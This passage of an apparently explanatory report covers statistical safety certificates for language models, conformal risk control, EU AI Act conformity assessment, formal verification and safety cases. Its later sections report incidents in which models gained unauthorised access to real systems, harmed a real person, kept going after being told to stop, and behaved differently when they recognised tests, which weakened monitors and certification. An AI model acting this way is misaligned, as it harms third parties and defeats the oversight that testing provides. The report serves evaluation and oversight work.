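$$U = \bar{g} + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

If costs range from −20 to 20, $\delta$ is 10% and the test uses 4,000 answers, the margin is 0.68, about four times the t-test's margin in the earlier example. A model therefore needs a lower average cost to pass, but the result is valid however the costs are distributed within that range.

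### New prompts and repeated tests

The certificate also stops applying when the prompts change. Suppose attacks make up 1% of the test prompts, and the assistant responds harmfully to 5% of the attacks but never to ordinary prompts, giving a harm rate of 0.05%. If attacks later make up 10% of prompts, the same model's harm rate rises to 0.5%, five times the limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that language changes, attackers adapt and users reword requests to avoid detection. Other researchers have extended Seldonian algorithms to populations whose make-up changes, but HC-RLHF assumes a fixed one. Even if the prompts were identical, test results would not show how a model behaves in use if it could detect tests and behaved differently in them.

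The guarantee also covers only one use of the safety set. A developer whose model fails will naturally adjust the training and try again. If each new model is just over the limit and has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%, even with a fresh safety set each time. Reusing the old set creates a further problem, because the developer may choose changes that happen to suit those prompts. A developer who expects up to ten attempts can use fresh prompts for each and set $\delta$ at 1%, which keeps the overall chance of passing a model that is over the limit at 10% or less.

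### Errors in the cost model

HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to guide training and to score answers in the final test. The test prompts are new, but any error in how the cost model scores a type of answer affects both training and testing.

Cost models often misjudge whether an answer is harmful. Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF. On test data, it correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or harmful and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. If it made mistakes equally often on safe and harmful answers, it would mark 14.3% of answers as harmful when the true rate was 0.1%, and 15.6% when the true rate was 2%. A cost model this inaccurate is nearly useless for checking a 0.1% limit, because false alarms would far outnumber the harmful answers.

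Training can make the cost model's errors more damaging. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts, and the cost model detects 858 of them and misses 142. Training then removes every harmful answer that the cost model can detect. The true harm rate is now 1.4%, but a test of 4,000 new answers with the same cost model finds no harm and gives an upper bound of 0.075% on the harm rate. Testing more answers this way would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

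Researchers have observed the same problem with learned rewards and call it over-optimisation. Chittepu and colleagues cite work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which the score from the learned reward kept rising while the real quality of the answers fell. Later research found a similar pattern in methods such as DPO. Cost models may well have this problem too, since developers train them in much the same way.

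HC-RLHF has another weakness, which is that Chittepu and colleagues train its cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that give a cost of zero its meaning in Safe RLHF. Rankings depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well. This training therefore doesn't give a threshold of zero, or −12, a fixed meaning in terms of human judgement. A model can meet the threshold with high confidence without anyone knowing what share of its answers people would call harmful.

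For a limit such as 0.1%, the simplest solution is to have people judge the outputs in the final test. Judging three thousand reports at two minutes each would take 100 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree, but training has not taught the model to exploit their particular errors. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses a related problem with POSTPI, an algorithm that uses human preferences to give high-confidence guarantees about performance when the true reward is unknown.

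### Conformal risk control

HC-RLHF can only accept or reject a finished model. Conformal risk control instead uses held-out data to adjust a setting, such as how strictly a filter screens the model's answers. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on example $i$ at strictness $\lambda$, and no loss exceeds $B$, the developer chooses the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha$$

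where $\alpha$ is the limit. Adding $B$ allows for the worst possible result on the next example. Suppose the loss is 1 when the filter lets a harmful report through and 0 otherwise, the limit is 2%, and the provider has 999 judged reports. It can choose the loosest filter that lets through at most 19 harmful ones, since (19 + 1)/1,000 is 2%.

The method makes no assumption about the language model, but it requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss must also never rise as the filter becomes stricter. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee differs from a Seldonian one because it limits the loss averaged over possible calibration samples as well as over prompts. If half of all samples led to a harm rate of 1% and half to 3%, the average would meet a 2% limit, but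 a provider with one deployed system could easily have the 3% version. The method is usually less conservative than a Seldonian one as a result.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each kind of input is generally impossible with a finite sample. However, researchers have developed approximate guarantees for topics and subgroups.

One application removes false claims from answers by splitting each answer into claims, giving each a confidence score and deleting those below a cut-off that the developer has calibrated on held-out answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that developers often use a language model to make the remaining text readable, which can introduce new false claims. Its method instead makes reliable answers more likely during generation.

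Stricter filtering can also increase the share of the remaining claims that are false. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, and the filter deletes two of the true ones, that share rises from 25% to 50%. Prinster and colleagues therefore extend the method to losses that can rise and fall. Their calibration starts from the strictest setting and loosens it only while every setting along the way meets the limit. The average loss is then at most $\alpha + K\epsilon$, where $K$ now limits how fast the loss changes with the setting, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen setting depends on a single example. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of false claims stayed at or below every target tested, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as earlier methods.

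### Correcting for a faulty score

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe a way to limit harm using an automatic score that may be inaccurate. People rate the harm of a sample of answers, and the developer uses their ratings to choose a cut-off for the automatic score. The system then generates answers until one scores below the cut-off. This limits the average human-rated harm of the worst answers, for example the worst 10%. The limit holds even if the automatic score is poor, but the cut-off becomes stricter and the system has to generate more answers.

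The theorem for Chen and colleagues' main method holds only as the number of rated prompts grows without bound, although they describe their guarantees as valid for finite samples. Two more conservative versions do have finite-sample guarantees. All three met their targets on toxic language from Llama 2 7B. However, the "human" ratings in this test came from an existing toxicity model, and the automatic scores came from a deliberately biased copy of it. With real people, calibration could have required rating as many as 192,000 answers, because it used 6,000 prompts with up to 32 answers each.

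Prinster and colleagues adjust the model's answer probabilities instead of filtering its answers. They start from a model $\pi_0$ that already meets the limit and a more capable model $\pi_t$ that may not, and combine them as

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(y \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the safe model answers a prompt harmfully 1% of the time and the capable one 10%. With $\beta = 2$, the combined model does so about 2.2% of the time. Calibration on the safe model's past answers selects the largest $\beta$ that keeps the estimated risk within the limit. This can make it possible to use a model that a Seldonian test would reject, but the exact calculation requires too much computation, so in practice the method relies on estimates. The only language model it was tested on had 14 million parameters and generated artificial sequences that imitate a problem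 in molecular design, so there is little evidence yet about how well it would work for a chatbot.

| Method | What it limits | Form of the guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with no harmful answers | Share of harmful answers | 95% confidence for one finished model | Independent, representative prompts; accurate judge |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost | At most a share $\delta$ of runs return a model over the limit | The same, plus a near-normal average or bounded costs |
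| Conformal risk control | Average loss | Holds on average over calibration samples | Exchangeable examples; bounded loss that never rises with strictness |
| Chen and colleagues | Human-rated harm among the worst answers | Probability of at least $1-\delta$ in large samples | Independent prompts from a fixed population; human ratings for calibration |
| Prinster and colleagues' combined model | Average loss | Holds on average, plus a term for instability | A known safe model; stable prompts; accurate probability weights |

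Many systems combine several models, each with its own filter. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that existing guarantees do not measure how much each stage adds to the overall error rate. Suppose a small model answers 80% of queries with a 1% error rate and passes the rest to a larger model, which gets 6% of these harder queries wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. If the small model later passes half the queries to the larger model and both models' error rates stay the same, the overall rate rises to 3.5%. A provider therefore has to test the assembled system, including the rule that decides which model answers.

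## From a passed test to verified compliance

If the screening assistant passes a test of 3,000 reports, none of them harmful, its provider has a statistical certificate for the 0.1% limit. Verified compliance is a stronger finding because it requires a justification, which outsiders can check, that the deployed system meets the requirement as the law states it.

A regulator or court first has to accept the provider's measure as a valid interpretation of the rule. They could reject a definition of harm that leaves out invented facts, however good the test was.

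The test also has to cover the whole system that recruiters use. If the model alone writes harmful reports 0.5% of the time and a filter blocks 90% of those, harmful reports reach recruiters about 0.05% of the time. If the provider later adds a tool that looks up applicants online, the reports may disclose private information that wasn't in any application. The old test didn't measure that risk, so each update needs its own evidence.

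Monitoring during use can catch unplanned changes. Suppose staff review 250 randomly chosen reports a month, and a single harmful one triggers an investigation. If the harm rate has risen from 0.05% to 0.5%, the review triggers an investigation in 71% of months, compared with 12% at the original rate. The assistant writes about 16,700 reports a month, so at the higher rate recruiters would receive about 83 harmful ones during a month of monitoring.

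Finally, someone other than the developer must be able to check all this. The AI Act requires such a check in advance for only some high-risk systems.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. In some cases it involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. Article 43 assigns the task as follows:

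| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems in Annex III without such standards or specifications, or with only partial use of them | A notified body |
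| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product designates, often a notified body |

The provider of the screening assistant therefore assesses itself. Under Annex VI, it checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system. All of this can happen without anyone outside the provider examining the assistant. Market surveillance authorities can later demand the documentation and datasets and, in limited circumstances, the source code.

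A notified body works from the same kind of documentation but can question it. Annex VII gives it access to the training and test data. It can ask for more tests, or run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products, and the notified body must reassess the system before extending one.

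### Where a constraint fits in the file

A training constraint could appear in several parts of the technical documentation that Annex IV requires. The provider must describe what the system is designed to optimise for and any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements. The objective, the thresholds and the final multipliers would all be relevant to that description. If the duality gap is small, the multipliers also indicate roughly how much each limit reduced performance.

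A statistical certificate belongs with the test reports, which the responsible staff must date and sign. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. For the screening assistant, the provider would use this explanation to defend its definition of harm and its choice of 0.1%.

Article 9 comes closest to the language of constrained training. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose. A provider that trained under a constraint already has such a threshold. However, the requirement covers only testing, so a model trained with a fixed penalty can meet it equally well.

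Thresholds could also help with updates. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but the Act's definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned in the original assessment. The provider could describe its retraining procedure in advance and commit to releasing a new version only if it passes the same tests. This would not cover a new tool or use that the original assessment left out.

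### What online compliance checkers assess

Smaller providers may turn to free online compliance checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these, selected from 45. Eight use questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse documents or test results.

Ten of the 12 tools cover the Act's prohibited practices and its rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main technical and organisational requirements for high-risk systems. Four cover Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the researchers, a few questions can be enough to classify a system, whereas the later articles require evidence about data, logs, testing and oversight. Many of the tools are meant only to classify systems, which partly explains these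 gaps.

Tao and colleagues also filled in the eight questionnaires for six AI systems, including one for screening CVs, and collected 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction. Most of these named a legal duty without explaining how to fulfil it.

None of the tools checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. One chatbot classified the same system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its classification after the user objected. Tao and colleagues advise using the tools for orientation, "not as evidence of compliance".

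COMPL-AI, one of the 12, comes closer to a real test because it scores a model on benchmarks matched to the Act's requirements. Even so, a general benchmark would not show how the screening assistant behaves with its own prompt, tools and filters.

### Rules that software can enforce exactly

Some requirements need no statistical test because developers can build them into the software. In *Can Requirements Make Machine Learning Safer?*, Giunchiglia (2026) argues for compiling logical requirements into a neural network's architecture so that its outputs are "compliant by design". Her examples come from autonomous driving, tabular data generation and systems that combine neural networks with logic.

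Suppose the assistant may recommend a driver for interview only if the driver holds a licence. Its network estimates a 70% probability that the assistant should recommend an applicant and a 40% probability that the applicant has a licence. A final layer can replace the 70% with the smaller of the two numbers, 40%. If the cut-off for both decisions is 50%, the assistant cannot recommend anyone it classifies as unlicensed. It can still misread an application and classify an unlicensed driver as licensed.

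Developers can enforce a format on a language model in a similar way. At each step, software works out which tokens the format allows and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the recommendation field may contain only "interview" or "reject", every finished report will contain one of them.

This can hide useful information. Suppose the model gives "interview" a probability of 5%, "reject" 3%, and other answers, mostly "unclear", 92%. If the software removes the other answers and rescales the rest, "interview" rises to 62.5%. The recruiter then sees a recommendation but not the model's uncertainty, so the provider should allow "unclear" as an answer, even though the format check passes with or without it.

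### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification tries to prove that a network has a property for every input in a given range. Consider a tiny network with one input, $x$, between 0.4 and 0.6:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x-1) + \max(0,\ 1-x)$$

The first term lies between 0 and 0.2, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the ranges proves that the output is between 0.4 and 0.8. This bound is correct but loose, because the two terms never reach their maximums at the same input. The true range is 0.5 to 0.6. To prove a limit of 0.7, a verifier has to split the problem into two cases. Below $x = 0.5$ the output is $1-x$, and above it the output is $x$, so it never exceeds 0.6 in either case.

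Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$, although good algorithms can rule out most without checking each one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of this size for a drone collision-avoidance system. These networks had five inputs, and engineers could precisely state requirements such as which way to turn when another aircraft approaches from the left.

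Language models are much harder to verify. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published a verification method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They applied it to text classifiers with up to three layers and proved that small changes to the internal representation of one or two words would not alter the result. Large language models have dozens of layers, and the calculated ranges tend to widen with each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Above all, a proof needs a mathematical definition of the property, and nobody has one for "harmful report". A verifier could use a cost model's score instead, but the proof would then be about the score rather than about whether the report is harmful.

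A narrower guarantee is possible for the filter around a language model. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence against attackers who add text to the end of a harmful request. The system deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum, and blocks the request if the filter flags the original or any shortened version. If the filter flags the harmful request on its own, the system is certain to block it with any added ending up to that maximum length, because one of the shortened versions is the request without the ending.

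The guarantee does not cover attackers who reword the request itself, and it depends on which requests the filter classifies as harmful. Repeated checks also increase the number of harmless requests blocked. For endings of up to 20 tokens, the system makes 21 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would block 19% of harmless requests.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and co-authors propose a much broader use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

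- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The argument for this approach is that testing covers only a sample of situations, and a capable system may meet conditions that nobody tested. A proof covers every situation that the world model includes. The verifier also does not have to analyze the whole neural network. For example, a language model could write a program to rank applicants, and a separate checker could prove that the program never uses their recorded sex. If AI systems become good at writing such proofs, this kind of checking could take little effort.

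That example also shows the main weakness, since the program could satisfy the specification and still disadvantage women by marking down career breaks. Andrew Dickson raises a related objection about the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about a mathematical description, and that people cannot describe the physical world accurately enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. Even a flawless proof therefore leaves the specification and the world model unverified.

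Dalrymple and co-authors acknowledge that both parts are difficult to build, but argue that a world model can include uncertainty and that experts can inspect its assumptions. Their argument is persuasive for narrow engineering problems with well-understood physics, but much less so for hiring, where the provider would have to model how recruiters react to a report and define unlawful discrimination mathematically.

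A statistical certificate such as HC-RLHF's has the same weakness. The constraint corresponds to the specification, and the assumed population of prompts corresponds to the world model.

### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

Several incidents in 2026 showed that assumptions about a test can be wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

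In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After a closer investigation, it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards believing this and that they had acted recklessly. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

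Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this serious in its tests before release. None of those tests set a task with no permitted solution in a setting that showed signs of both simulation and reality. In a later simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time.

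Testing a model without safeguards can also overstate the risk of the deployed system. These models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products, and Anthropic found that one set of these safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. But safeguards can fail too, and a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as not real.

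In a separate incident in July, Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real person during an AISI test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. The model continued in every run even with all 16, and in three of 25 runs when it was also explicitly told to stop.

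They also asked the model directly about the situation. Once they had added about four pieces of information, it said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment often took actions that the models themselves said would harm real people. A provider therefore can't establish how an assistant behaves during a long task by asking it which actions would be wrong.

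Newer Anthropic models behaved better but also wrote more often that they might be taking part in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

An assistant that recognises tests could be certified and still exceed the harm limit in use. Suppose the screening assistant recognises 60% of test applications as tests and handles all of those perfectly, but writes harmful reports for 0.2% of the others. A large test would measure a harm rate of 0.08%, within the 0.1% limit. In use, where no application is a test, the rate would be 0.2%.

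More realistic tests can reduce this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use, though it still lists the models' awareness of being tested as a limitation. A provider can also review a random sample of real reports, which avoids the problem as long as the assistant cannot tell which reports people will check.

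Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that the setting was simulated. The incidents showed that models sometimes write this in real use too. Failing a test can therefore be informative even when passing it would be weak evidence of safety.

### Safety cases and outside review

Because no single test is enough, some developers now combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

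Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. These arguments concern catastrophic risk, not the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but they include evidence on monitoring and safeguards that a test of a model's answers leaves out.

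METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

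The review was only partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their criticism carries weight partly because Anthropic could have blocked it.

Outside review can also improve a developer's own checks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for security incidents and found three. It found a fourth after gathering more transcripts to share with METR. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

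Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that audits can achieve much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would prioritize producing evidence and have investigators publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators.

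### What a stated threshold gives an auditor

Cotra writes about loss of control over advanced AI, but her complaint about vague claims supports Ramirez and colleagues' argument that a stated threshold at least gives an auditor something definite to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an example from another area. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that models had already crossed the threshold. METR could not have raised that specific disagreement if Anthropic had not stated a threshold.

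The word "plausible" also shows that a threshold does little to settle whether a model complies unless both sides agree on how to measure the quantity. A precise limit on a poor measure can even do damage, as it would have if Google had capped mentions of shortcuts in its model's reasoning. The auditor therefore needs the definition of harm, the instructions to reviewers and the sampling method as well as the threshold. The auditor should also choose the test cases, so that the provider cannot train the model on them.

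With that information, an audit of the screening assistant could be fairly simple. The auditor draws 3,000 reports at random from a year's use and has independent reviewers judge them. If 0.3% of the assistant's reports are harmful, the reviewers should find about nine and have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding none. Nine harmful reports in 3,000 would be strong evidence against a claim that at most 0.1% are harmful. If the provider had claimed only an "appropriate" level of safety, the auditor would first have to decide how many harmful reports that allows.
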